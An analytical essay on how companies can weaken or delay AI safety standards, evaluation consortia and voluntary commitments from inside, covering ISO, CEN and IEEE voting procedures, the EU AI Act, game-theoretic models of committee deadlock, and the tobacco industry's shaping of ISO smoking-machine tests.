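# How members dilute or delay AI safety standards, evaluation consortia and voluntary commitments from within

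## What is spoiler participation, and how do the groups it affects work?

Spoiler participation means joining a group, or staying in one, to weaken or slow what the group produces. In AI safety, these groups write technical standards, run shared tests of AI systems or issue joint public promises. Nearly all of them want the large AI developers as members, because the developers know the technology and will have to apply the result. A developer that dislikes the likely result can therefore try to weaken or delay it from inside.

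An older dispute over a file format shows how much influence membership can give. In September 2007, national standards bodies voted down Office Open XML, a Microsoft document format, and submitted 3,500 comments. By the end of March 2008, enough of them had changed their votes for it to pass, the International Organization for Standardization announced (ISO, 2008). In the first round, a rush of companies had joined Sweden's committee shortly before it voted, and Sweden's standards body then annulled the vote. Most of the new members wanted the standard to pass, but a spoiler can use membership in the same way to weaken or delay one.

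Spoiler participation has three elements: membership, conduct that weakens or slows the group's work, and intent. Membership means any standing that lets an actor speak, draft or vote inside the group. The conduct can be dilution, which changes a text so that it demands less (for example, by narrowing its scope or adding "where feasible"), or delay, which postpones the text. Intent is hard for an outsider to establish, because minutes and ballots record what a member did, and comparing drafts can show what changed afterwards, but neither shows why the member did it. A company that gets a strict testing rule loosened because its engineers think it unworkable has diluted the standard but is not a spoiler, although the resulting text is just as weak.

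Several similar behaviours lack one of these elements. A firm that presses ministers to drop a standard but takes no part in the committee is lobbying from outside. A firm that refuses to join gives up its vote and leaves the members free to write a stricter standard, though perhaps one that fewer companies will use. Free-riders benefit from the work but leave it to others, which can slow a project they would be happy to see succeed.

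ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have a rule against free-riding. Under the current edition of their joint *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026), a participating country drops to observer status if it ignores a reminder after either missing two committee meetings in a row and naming no experts, or skipping a required ballot. Nobody has a similar rule for intent. A spoiler may file the same comments and cast the same vote as an honest objector, with intent the only difference between them.

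### Where the idea comes from

The word "spoiler" in this sense comes from research on how civil wars end. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Stedman defined spoilers as leaders and parties who see a negotiated peace as a threat to their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. He sorted them by how much they want. A limited spoiler has a bounded demand, such as a share of power or security for its followers. A greedy spoiler's demands grow or shrink with the losses and risks it expects from pressing them. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not settle for less. The right response depends on the type, because a concession can satisfy a limited spoiler but may encourage a greedy one and will not satisfy a total one.

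Stedman also separated spoilers inside an agreement from those outside it. An inside spoiler works by stealth, signing and professing support but then failing to carry out its obligations. Outside spoilers never joined, or the other parties kept them out, and they tend to attack openly. He later also distinguished cases by the number of spoilers and by whether the leader, the followers or both want to spoil the agreement, in the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000).

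Much of this applies to committees. Spoiler participation is inside spoiling by definition. The three types also have plausible counterparts: one company might want a single clause removed but support the rest, another might keep asking for as much as the committee will give, and a third might accept no standard at all. The point about leaders and followers is also useful, because a company's engineers may want a strong standard that its public-policy staff do not.

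Stedman's idea of a spoiler is harder to apply to committees because there is no violence. An attack on a ceasefire identifies the spoiler in a civil war, but a committee member can obstruct through comments, amendments and negative votes, which the rules exist to protect. Stedman could also assume that peace was worth having, whereas a draft standard may be bad, in which case everyone benefits if a member stops it.

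### Three kinds of group

A standards body publishes rules or guidelines for repeated use and adopts them by consensus under written procedures. The members of ISO and the IEC are national bodies, and each country has one delegation and one vote in their joint committees. Their joint subcommittee for AI is SC 42. Two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC (which covers electrotechnical standards), also have national members, and their joint committee for AI is JTC 21. The IEEE is an international association of engineers. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, some of its working groups consist of individuals and others of organisations, so a company can sit in certain IEEE groups under its own name, while at ISO it has to go through a national body.

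Many standards institutions publish almost nothing about who proposed a standard or helped draft it, which is partly why Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. The lack of public information is a serious obstacle to studying spoilers, because even membership, the easiest part of the definition to check, can be hard to confirm.

An evaluation consortium brings developers, researchers and public bodies together to design or run shared tests. Roberts and Ziosi observe in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, engineering groups such as MLCommons and government AI safety institutes now publish benchmarks, guidance and technical reports that often do the same job as formal standards. These groups have no common rules, so each one's charter and contracts determine who picks the tests and who sees the results.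 A developer's influence may come less from its vote than from what it can withhold, especially access to an unreleased model. The overlap with formal standards also lets a member turn to another institution, and Roberts and Ziosi warn of "forum shopping", in which companies and states pick whichever institution suits them.

Voluntary commitments have the fewest formal procedures of the three. Companies or states agree on a public promise that no law requires, as sixteen AI companies did with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. There is normally no vote or appeal. Any prospective signer can refuse to sign unless the wording is softened, and the organisers have reason to listen because they want well-known signers. After signing, each company largely decides what the commitments require of it.

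### One standard from proposal to appeal

Formal standards bodies show most clearly what a member can do, because their rules are public. Suppose a national body proposes an international standard to SC 42 on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Countries in SC 42 are either P-members, which must vote and contribute, or observers.

**Proposal.** P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote. To pass, a proposal needs approval from two-thirds of those voting, and at least five supporters (four in a committee of 16 or fewer) must promise to send experts. A member can oppose the proposal openly or, more quietly, vote yes and send no experts. A no vote counts only if it includes a written justification, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge the quality of that justification.

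A member can narrow a standard's scope before drafting begins by getting a few words changed. For example, changing "AI models" to "AI products on the market" excludes models that a company uses only internally. Widening the scope later takes consensus and then a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, so a little over a third of those voting can keep it narrow.

A working group of experts drafts the text. National bodies appoint most of them, and under the *Directives* these experts act in a personal capacity rather than as their country's representatives. A project leader manages the work and edits the draft unless the committee names a separate editor. The group proceeds by consensus, which favours people who come to every meeting with prepared wording.

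**Comments.** The committee then circulates the draft for comment for at least eight weeks and must respond to every comment. If the secretariat proposes to move on and two P-members disagree, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting. If members still don't agree, another round can take 24 weeks: up to 12 to issue a new draft, eight for comments and four to compile them.

Whether the draft is ready for the next stage depends on consensus, which ISO/IEC defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance uses the same definition and reserves "unanimity" for a vote with nobody against.

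The committee's leadership decides whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If too small a share of the affected interests supports the objection, the leadership records it and carries on. If the opposition does qualify, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed; ISO/IEC state that such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". A lone objector at ISO is therefore entitled to a hearing and a reply but cannot stop the work. How long this takes depends a good deal on the chair.

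The draft now goes to **public enquiry**, a 12-week vote open to all national bodies, P-members or not. They are supposed to gather views at home first, which gives companies another chance to influence the draft through their national committees. A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. If the vote fails, the committee can revise the draft, cancel the project or turn the text into a Technical Specification, a document of lower standing that committees use when they can't agree on a full standard.

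The workload at this stage can be heavy, as it was for Office Open XML. ISO staff and delegates reduced the 3,500 comments to just over 1,000 separate issues, which they had five days in Geneva to resolve, about 200 a day. The delegates discussed the priorities and settled the rest by voting. Honest reviewers of a bad draft can produce that many comments as easily as people trying to block a good one.

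If the committee has made technical changes since the enquiry, national bodies normally get six more weeks for a final yes-or-no vote. Nobody can change the substance at this stage, and the committee keeps new comments for the next revision. A member that wants to dilute the standard has to act earlier, because by now it can only help vote the draft down.

A P-member can appeal a committee's action or inaction on the grounds that it breaks the rules, or that it harms international trade or a public interest such as safety. The appeal can go from the subcommittee's parent committee to the technical management board and then to the ISO or IEC council. Work continues in the meantime, up to and including the final vote, so an appeal may delay publication but should not stop the drafting.

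The central office cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months or the final vote within 36, though a project can get one extension of up to a year. The limits are meant to stop projects from drifting, but a member who wants to block a project could try to make it miss the deadline. Three or four extra rounds of comments, at 24 weeks each, would use up most of the 30 months.

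### How many votes it takes

Approval thresholds differ between bodies. CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations (2026) give the thresholds for CEN, and doc.surf's encyclopedia-style entry *IEEE Standards Association* gives those for the IEEE.

| Body | Who votes | What a draft needs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
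| CEN | National bodies | 55% of votes in favour, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all countries voting |
| IEEE | A balloting group | 75% of ballots returned, and 75% of those in favour |

CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes. At each of these standards bodies, blocking a draft takes fewer votes than passing it. A little over a quarter of the votes will stop a draft at ISO or the IEEE, and at CEN a few populous countries can block a draft that most members support. Abstentions are not counted at ISO and CEN, while at the IEEE unreturned ballots make the 75% return rate harder to reach.

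A company cannot defeat an ISO draft without winning over the national bodies of many countries. It has the most influence before voting starts, in the choice of scope and in the working group, where one well-prepared expert can shape a paragraph that hardly anyone else has time to read. The IEEE gives individual objectors somewhat more influence. Its working-group procedures let anyone with an interest state a position and have the group consider it (IEEE, 2024). Under its 2018 bylaws, those handling a ballot had to give reasons whenever they did not accept a comment in full and make a reasonable attempt to resolve each negative vote that came with comments (IEEE, 2019).

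### Why a European standard carries legal weight

Most standards bind nobody until a government or a customer requires them, but European law gives some a stronger role. Since 1985 the EU has often written only "essential requirements" into its product laws and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI draft at the European Commission's request. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that it assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a product that meets the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

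The Commission's request for standards under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers the duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A company can prove compliance another way, but following the standard is safer and more predictable, so the people who write it decide much of what the law requires in practice. If the Act requires "appropriate" testing and a light test meets the standard, the light test is enough, at least until someone gets the standard's citation withdrawn. Wording agreed at ISO can have the same effect in Europe because, as Roberts and Ziosi note, many European AI standards derive from ISO/IEC texts.

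The Commission has some control over this. In the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* case, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their drafting in detail. Seven Commission officials hold observer seats in JTC 21. They advise on what the Act means but do not vote or draft, and the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. Its main power is to refuse citation, but a refusal leaves companies with no harmonised standard, which would help a member who wanted delay.

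Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, staff count votes on standards requested by the Commission twice, once for all members and once for a core group, broadly the national bodies of EU and associated countries. If the two results still differ after discussion, the core group's view prevails. This keeps countries outside the core from deciding what EU law will mean, but it doesn't control which companies supply the experts in each national delegation.

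In Europe, delay can also hold back national standards. Once CEN or CENELEC opens a project, a "standstill" obliges national members to avoid anything that would prejudice the common standard. A national body that wants to publish its own rule on the same subject has to ask CEN-CENELEC for an exemption, and the answer can take five months. So while a committee such as JTC 21 runs behind its timetable, a country that wants a stricter standard sooner cannot simply publish one.

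## Why would a member join a group in order to weaken or slow it?

Committee work costs money, so a company that joins to weaken a standard must expect to get back more than it spends. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites an estimate that a medium or large company that only uses standards spends $50,000 a year on salaries, travel and fees for each standards body it joins. Companies that contribute technology may spend considerably more. Even so, Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 such bodies in 2003. These sums are small compared with what a strict rule could cost a large AI developer, but they deter people with little at stake. Farrell and Simcoe therefore expect committees to contain too many firms with a strong interest in a particular result.

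### What a member gets

A survey of German manufacturers gives some idea of what companies want from standards committees. *Motives to standardize* (Blind and Mangelsdorf, 2016) reports how 268 electrical-engineering and machinery firms that took part in formal standard-setting rated twelve motives in 2008, from −2 (low importance) to +2 (high importance). Designing industry-friendly regulations rated highest, at 1.18. Getting their own content into standards scored 0.82, and preventing standards that conflict with their interests scored 0.79. Solving the company's own technical problems rated lowest, at −0.06.

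These scores support only cautious conclusions, because only about 9% of the companies approached for the survey replied, and an "industry-friendly" rule may simply be one that engineers can apply. But the ranking does suggest that defensive motives are common, so joining partly for self-protection is weak evidence that a company is a spoiler.

Members also get early information, which makes a seat worth having even if every attempt to change the text fails. Blind and Mangelsdorf point out that participants know the coming technical and regulatory requirements before outsiders do and can adapt their products sooner. In their survey, a head start in knowledge scored 0.70, and picking up knowledge from undocumented committee discussions scored 0.59. A company that dislikes a draft can use the same information to work out which clauses will hurt it and who supports them.

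Joining a voluntary programme can also make people less likely to demand a law. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, and a 2017 version of the paper reported an effect only when nearly all had joined. A company that hopes to put off a law therefore has a reason to join, to bring in its competitors and to keep the terms mild enough that nobody stays out. A weak programme with full membership may suit it better than the group's collapse, which could remind officials why they wanted a law.

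The experiments measured what people wanted but didn't show that a legislature dropped a bill. Theory points the same way, though. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models regulators, activists and companies together and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Because some of that saving is real, a voluntary programme that displaces a law isn't always a loss to the public.

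### Committee work as a war of attrition

Delay can win arguments inside a committee as well as put off laws outside it. Farrell and Simcoe's model shows how, and also why some delay is useful. (Farrell and Simcoe published the final version in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2012.)

Two companies back rival proposals for the same standard. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's. They can neither compromise nor pay each other to concede, so the deadlock lasts until one gives up, and neither earns anything from the standard in the meantime. Economists call this a war of attrition.

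When one company concedes, the committee adopts its rival's proposal, which has quality *q*. The winner receives *Wq* and the loser *Lq*. Both amounts are positive, so even the loser prefers this outcome to no standard, but *W* is larger than *L*. Farrell and Simcoe call the gap vested interest and measure it as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*. If *v* is 0.5, the winner gets one and a half times as much as the loser.

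At every moment each company has to decide whether to hold out a little longer. Waiting postpones the benefits of a standard. That costs a company the same however good its own proposal is, because if it concedes it will be using its rival's. Waiting also brings a chance that the rival will concede, which is worth more to a company with a better proposal. For the company on the point of giving up, the cost and the benefit are equal:

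*r* × *L* × *G*(*q*) = *λ* × (*W* − *L*) × *q*

Here *r* is the discount rate (how much value is lost by waiting a year), *G*(*q*) is the average quality of proposals at least as good as *q*, and *λ* is the rate at which the rival is likely to concede. When both companies reason this way, the one with the worse proposal gives up first and the committee ends up with the better standard. Each company would exaggerate if asked how good its proposal was, but the losses from holding out are large enough to separate good proposals from bad ones.

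Reaching agreement takes longer as vested interest (*v*) increases. When *v* is near zero, the better proposal wins almost at once, but when *v* is large, two good proposals can block each other for years, even though the committee would gain little by finding out which is slightly better. In Simcoe's data on internet standards, stronger vested interests are also associated with slower decisions.

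Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral member who cannot judge the proposals and can end the deadlock only by choosing one at random. This member should wait as long as the proposals still in the contest are, on average, enough better than the one whose backer is about to concede. The condition is that *G*(*q*) is greater than (1 + *v*)*q*, where *q* is now the quality of the proposal about to drop out. For many common distributions of quality, there is a single best time to step in. When vested interest is strong enough, choosing at random immediately can be better than waiting.

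In a hypothetical case, quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, *v* is 0.5 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The neutral member should step in after about 17 months. By then any company with a proposal below 0.5 has conceded, so if both companies are still holding out, both proposals are in the better half. If nobody stepped in, a company with a proposal of quality 0.9 would hold out for more than eight years.

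Committees would find it awkward to announce that they choose standards at random, so Farrell and Simcoe suggest giving a neutral participant a tie-breaking vote. They find that this also gives companies more reason to improve their proposals than an uninterrupted contest does, because the winner benefits sooner.

### When deadlock pays

The model depends on both companies wanting a standard. This is reasonable for a plug or a file format, but a company facing a costly safety rule may be better off while the committee argues. Suppose deadlock saves it an amount *b* in each period. Its cost of waiting falls from *rLG*(*q*) to *rLG*(*q*) − *b*. If *b* is the larger term, the company will never concede, however poor its proposal is, so holding out no longer reveals anything about quality. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge a milder version of this problem, noting that small firms are often keener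 than large ones to have any standard at all, so the contest may favour large firms' proposals.

Some of their remedies also work less well for safety rules. A random choice gives a deliberately weak text an even chance of winning, so a safety committee would want a tie-breaker who can judge the proposals. Another way to lower vested interest is to include both sides' preferences as options, as in the X.25 data-network standard. Options in a compatibility standard make some products harder to connect, but if a safety standard offered a weaker test as an option, most companies would probably use it.

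A short delay can be enough for a spoiler to recover the cost of membership. Suppose, again with invented figures, that taking part costs a company $0.1 million a month for 24 months, or $2.4 million in all, and that each month without the standard saves it $2 million in testing. The company would recover its costs after 1.2 months of added delay, or about 1.3 months if it has to keep paying for its seat during the delay. An extra 24-week round of comments at ISO would save it about $11 million in testing.

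The company doesn't have to be confident of succeeding, either. A one-in-ten chance of a year's delay is worth the same on average as a certain delay of 1.2 months. If the company already sits on the committee for other reasons, such as getting information early, the only added expense is the staff time to write more comments, though it may also suffer damage if others conclude that it is stalling.

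The result depends almost entirely on the $2 million. A company saves nothing by delaying the standard if it already runs the tests, or if no law or customer would make it follow the standard. Delay is most valuable when a legal duty can't take full effect without the standard, or when a government has agreed to wait for the standard.

### The least enthusiastic member

A member can also gain by weakening the text. In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal, writing about international fisheries, proposed the law of the least ambitious programme: if an agreement needs the consent of every significant party, and the parties consider it only on its own merits, they will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. According to Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, the law assumes that decisions require unanimity and that the parties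 are rational and care only about their own results. Underdal later narrowed the claim to "pivotal" parties, those the agreement cannot do without.

Most standards bodies don't require unanimity, so it matters how much voting weakens the law's effect. In a simple example, seven members choose how strict a testing rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each accepts any level up to its own limit and would rather have no rule than a stricter one. Their limits are 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and the group adopts the strictest level that can pass.

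Under unanimity the result is 2, because one member will accept nothing higher. A two-thirds rule requires five votes out of seven, and exactly five members accept 6, so the result rises to 6. The reluctant member still votes no but can no longer block the result. New members then join, each with a limit of 2.

| New members | Total members | Votes needed for two-thirds | Strictest level that passes |
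|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 2 |

The third newcomer weakens the standard most. Six of the original members would still accept 5, but the group now needs seven votes, and the seventh has to come from someone with a limit of 2. A supermajority rule thus prevents one reluctant member from holding down the standard but lets a large enough minority do so, which rewards anyone who can bring in allies. Under a simple majority rule, the ten members would still agree on 5.

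Members can also easily misstate their limits. Suppose the most reluctant of the original seven would accept a strictness of 5 but insists on 2. If the others believe it, the unanimity rule makes the standard three points weaker than it could have been.

Hovi and Sprinz are more optimistic than Underdal about consensus. They note that many international bodies vote, although consensus is more common in practice than in the formal rules. In one database of environmental agreements, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules that members used. A written voting rule may therefore have less effect than the example suggests if members are reluctant to use it.

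The order of votes can also matter. Suppose one member wants a strict text and another wants a weak one, but each has a veto and would accept either text over nothing. If the strict text comes up first, the member who wants the weak text can veto it, knowing that the other will then settle for the weak one. If the weak text comes up first, the other member can use the same tactic to get the strict one.

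Hovi and Sprinz point out that if the existing rule stays in force when members fail to agree, requiring consensus favours that rule, whether it is weak or strict. Parties to the convention on trade in endangered species need a two-thirds majority to ban trade in a species and the same majority to lift the ban, so a little over a third can keep a ban in place. A spoiler therefore has the most to gain before a group adopts its first text. If the group adopts a strict standard, the rules that helped the spoiler will help members who want to keep it.

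### Does wide membership make an agreement weaker?

The newcomers in the voting example illustrate a broader claim that it is hard for an agreement to be demanding and also have many members. Political scientists call this the trade-off between depth and participation. If it holds, inviting every large AI developer into a group would weaken the agreement even if none of them meant any harm, which would be a reason to start with a small group.

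Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the argument using a model by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. Eleven states line up by how far they want to cut pollution, and members vote on one level for everybody. If all eleven join, a simple majority settles on the preference of the sixth. If only the five keenest join, the result is the preference of the third, which is much stricter. (The original model used a two-thirds majority, but the logic is the same.)

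Gilligan shows that the trade-off comes from requiring every member to follow an identical rule. When members can bargain over different levels, adding a reluctant state need not lower what the others do, and leaving it out only loses its contribution. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, did not hold every country to the same quantity. Many treaties can avoid the trade-off this way, but it is harder for technical standards, which usually set one text for everyone. An AI commitment could place heavier duties on developers of more capable models. But if each company can choose its own level, the agreement may keep reluctant members by requiring almost nothing of them.

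The evidence for a trade-off between a treaty's depth and its participation is mixed. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compared 211 global environmental treaties by how many countries had ratified them by 2006. Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications, other things equal, which fits the trade-off. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Treaties with a procedure for settling disputes had 29% more ratifications, and those offering financial or technical help to all members had 79% more. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to water down a treaty to attract members.

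That conclusion seems a little generous. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had enforcement provisions, and they accept that many may be nominal, in which case states had no reason to fear them. They also counted ratifications of finished treaties, so they couldn't measure how much negotiators had already conceded to reluctant states. The finding about assistance is more encouraging, since it suggests that a group can sometimes attract a wide membership by offering help instead of weakening its terms.

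In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) found better support for the trade-off by estimating how much membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and later of the World Trade Organization, increased trade between members over time. Both institutions had their largest effect when they had the fewest members, and the effect eventually became statistically insignificant as more joined. Bearce and colleagues attribute this to consensus decision-making. Under the GATT, even a country that lost a dispute could block the report against it, so each new member added a possible veto. World trade also changed in other ways over those decades, so growth in membership may not fully explain the decline. Still, the result suggests that what each new member can block matters more than the size of the group.

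### When spoiling is a bad bet

Many companies would rather have a strict rule than no rule, so the reasoning above does not apply to them. A recognised standard can open markets, and in Europe, complying with a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. A company that wants those benefits will try to dilute the text but not to block it, and its threat to hold out may fail if the other members refuse to give in. Britain was the least ambitious party in the 1980s negotiations on a European directive about pollution from large combustion plants. Hovi and Sprinz describe how it gave way after other governments won over its allies with compensation.

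Uncertainty about a future standard also costs companies money. Blind and Mangelsdorf describe standards work as a way to reduce the risk of investing in technology that a later standard makes obsolete. A developer waiting for a testing standard may build the wrong safeguards or put off selling a product. In the delay example, if uncertainty costs the company $0.5 million a month, the net saving falls to $1.5 million a month and the company needs 1.6 months of delay to break even. If uncertainty costs more than $2 million a month, the company loses money from delay even if the seat is free.

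Some companies want strict rules. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of domestic health and safety standards, models when firms seek tighter standards for their own products and shows how they can get those standards by choosing what scientific information to provide. One possible reason to want strict rules is that they can cost competitors more. A leading AI developer with a large testing team might favour tests that a smaller company could hardly afford. The smaller company would then be the one asking for exemptions and more time, and it might well be right that the tests help the leader's market share more than they help safety.

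## How can obstruction be told from honest disagreement?

A spoiler and an honest objector can file identical comments, so an outsider can tell them apart only by evidence that a spoiler would leave more often than an honest objector would.

Internal documents can be much stronger evidence of obstruction than late comments, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 members object to drafts and 100 of them are spoilers. Sixty of the spoilers send a large batch of comments just before the deadline, but so do 270 of the 900 honest objectors, because they are busy. Only 18% of the members who send late batches are spoilers. Now suppose investigators search members' internal documents and find what looks like a plan to stall in those of 20 spoilers and one honest objector, who phrased an email badly. About 95% of the members with such documents are spoilers. However, the search misses the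 other 80 spoilers, so finding no such document doesn't prove that a member is honest.

### Evidence of intent, from strongest to weakest

Internal documents are the best evidence because people write them for colleagues and have little reason to disguise their aims. In 1991 the Tobacco Institute, the US cigarette industry's lobbying organisation, was planning how to oppose federal action on second-hand smoke. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* reports that the stated objective of one set of research projects was to "encourage adoption of a ventilation standard" and discourage a smoking ban. Anyone who saw only the research could have taken it for honest curiosity about air quality. *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), a World Health Organization expert committee's report, also concluded from company files that tobacco companies had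 deliberately tried for years to subvert the organisation's work.

Even so, a memo records what one employee wrote, perhaps to impress a manager, and whoever publishes the memos chooses which to quote. Such documents are also rare. Researchers could read the tobacco files only because US lawsuits had forced the companies to release them.

Nearly everyone on a committee is paid by an employer with an interest in the result, so pay alone is weak evidence of obstruction. Hidden pay is more suspicious. The tobacco industry had ventilation consultants join committees and attend conferences, often without disclosing their financial ties to it. Voting instructions show that a company coordinated votes, but it may have sincerely thought the draft was bad.

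A rush of new members before a ballot, as in Sweden's vote on Office Open XML, suggests that somebody recruited them. But many companies first hear of a standard shortly before the ballot, and both sides may recruit. The rush looks more like obstruction if the newcomers file no comments and never return after the vote.

Members' actions also sometimes contradict their stated reasons. A developer might tell a committee that a test is unworkable while running the same test in-house, or ask for six more months and then send nothing. One contradiction may only mean that two departments don't talk to each other. Repeated contradictions are harder to explain that way, especially if the member raises a new objection each time the committee resolves the last one.

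Comparing successive drafts shows whose wording survived. This is probably the best evidence of a member's effect on a text, but it is weak evidence of intent, since every committee member tries to get wording added or removed. Statistical comparison of committees is even weaker evidence about a particular member, because it can show that committees slow down when more money is at stake, but not who slowed them or why.

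Testimony from other participants is hard to place in this order. Génération Sans Tabac's *Delegations implicated in blocking WHO international negotiations* relays a press investigation into the February 2024 conference on the WHO's tobacco treaty. Negotiators, campaigners and health experts told the reporters that the Philippine delegation had played a decisive part in paralysing the talks. Participants can say who blocked what, but they know less about why, and some of them wanted the measures that failed.

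### How tobacco companies shaped the cigarette test

The best documented case is the machine that measures the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* describes the older ISO method, in which the machine takes one two-second puff of 35 millilitres every minute. Many filters have tiny ventilation holes, and the air the machine draws through them dilutes the smoke. Smokers cover some of the holes with their lips and fingers, so they inhale more than the machine measures.

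ISO's tobacco committee, TC 126, adopts such methods. CORESTA, a research organisation whose members were mainly tobacco companies, did most of the technical work. In a June 2001 paper in *Tobacco Control*, Stella Bialous and Derek Yach, then a senior official at the World Health Organization, used the companies' own files to trace how the two bodies worked together.

CORESTA developed a method, tested it across several laboratories and passed it to TC 126 to become an international standard. In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris research employee described CORESTA as "100% controlled by the industry" and TC 126 as about 80% industry. He recommended doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. When TC 126 met in South Africa in 1995, only seven of the 52 people present, apart from the secretariat, said they represented a national standards body. Two years later, CORESTA's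 minutes noted that ISO had approved a draft on measuring nicotine in air with only editorial changes. The draft was technically the same as one of CORESTA's methods, so in this case comparing the two texts would have shown where the standard came from, without any leaked files.

According to a 1990 Philip Morris document, the company preferred to work through international bodies because local authorities might lack technical expertise or bring in anti-smoking groups, but often accepted a "precooked" solution from a credible international organisation.

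The most damaging document is a 1993 memo by Manuel Bourlas, a Philip Morris executive, which plainly sets out what the company wanted, what it did and what resulted when it faced a European limit of 15 mg of tar per cigarette. He wrote that the company had seen the limit coming as early as 1988 and had assembled a team from 23 markets to harmonise the various national test methods. After three years of this work, a new ISO method gave readings about 1 mg lower. Measured tar in the Marlboro sold in Europe fell from about 15.5 mg, which was over the limit, to about 14.5 mg, although "no product change ever took place".

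The companies also knew that the machine understated what smokers inhaled, because they had fought each other over it. In the early 1980s British American Tobacco (BAT) sold a cigarette called Barclay with four air channels in the filter, which smokers' lips tended to block. BAT advertised 1 mg of tar, but the reading was 5 mg with the channels blocked. Philip Morris protested that the ISO method did not suit this design. BAT replied that all ventilated cigarettes deliver more to people than to machines, even if the gap was larger for Barclay. After arguing at ISO meetings in France, Turkey and China, they agreed in 1989 that CORESTA would develop a new method for channelled filters and leave the measurement of ordinary ones alone. They agreed to correct the flaw only where it gave one of them an advantage over the other.

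### What the tobacco documents leave open

Richard Baker, a BAT scientist, gave the industry's reply in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* (Baker 2014, first published in 2002). He accuses Bialous and Yach of relying on a few highly selective quotations. He points out that the US government's Federal Trade Commission specified the first smoking-machine standard in 1966, three years before CORESTA published a similar one. The test was meant to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, not to predict what a person inhales. National methods also differed enough to change tar readings by about 10%, so there was a technical case for the single ISO method that replaced them in 1991.

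Some of this is persuasive. The industry did not invent machine testing as a trick, and the drop in the Marlboro reading was about 6%, which is within the range of differences Baker describes. But the memo shows that Philip Morris organised the harmonisation because a legal limit was coming, and a company can solve a real technical problem while making sure the solution suits it.

The two sides also disagree about who sat on TC 126. Baker says tobacco companies made up only 44% of the membership, but Shatenstein, in *Smoke in the machine*, replies that nearly all the other members were the industry's partners and suppliers. He adds that Baker thanked 20 colleagues at rival tobacco companies for their help. Neither writer is neutral, since Baker worked for a cigarette maker and Shatenstein wrote in the journal that had published the original accusation.

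Internal documents cannot show what TC 126 would have done without the companies. Health groups had largely stayed away, so few people were there to propose a better test, and even a more balanced committee might have kept something close to the US government's method. The case is also an imperfect example of spoiler participation, which means joining someone else's project to weaken it, because the companies largely ran this project themselves. That is closer to dominance, the control of a committee by one interest.

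CORESTA (2006) reports that it set up a task force on alternative smoking methods in 2000. In 2018, ISO published an "intense" method that blocks all the filter's ventilation holes and takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds, drawing about three times as much per minute as the older method. The files that Bialous and Yach used are too early to show whether obstruction or ordinary slowness caused the 18-year gap.

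European limits still depend on the older method. According to DutchNews.nl (2022), the Dutch public health institute covered the holes in tests in 2018 and found up to 26 times the permitted tar, which is an extreme result. *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO than ISO* reports that emissions could be at least twice those under the ISO method when a machine copied the puffing of real Marlboro smokers.

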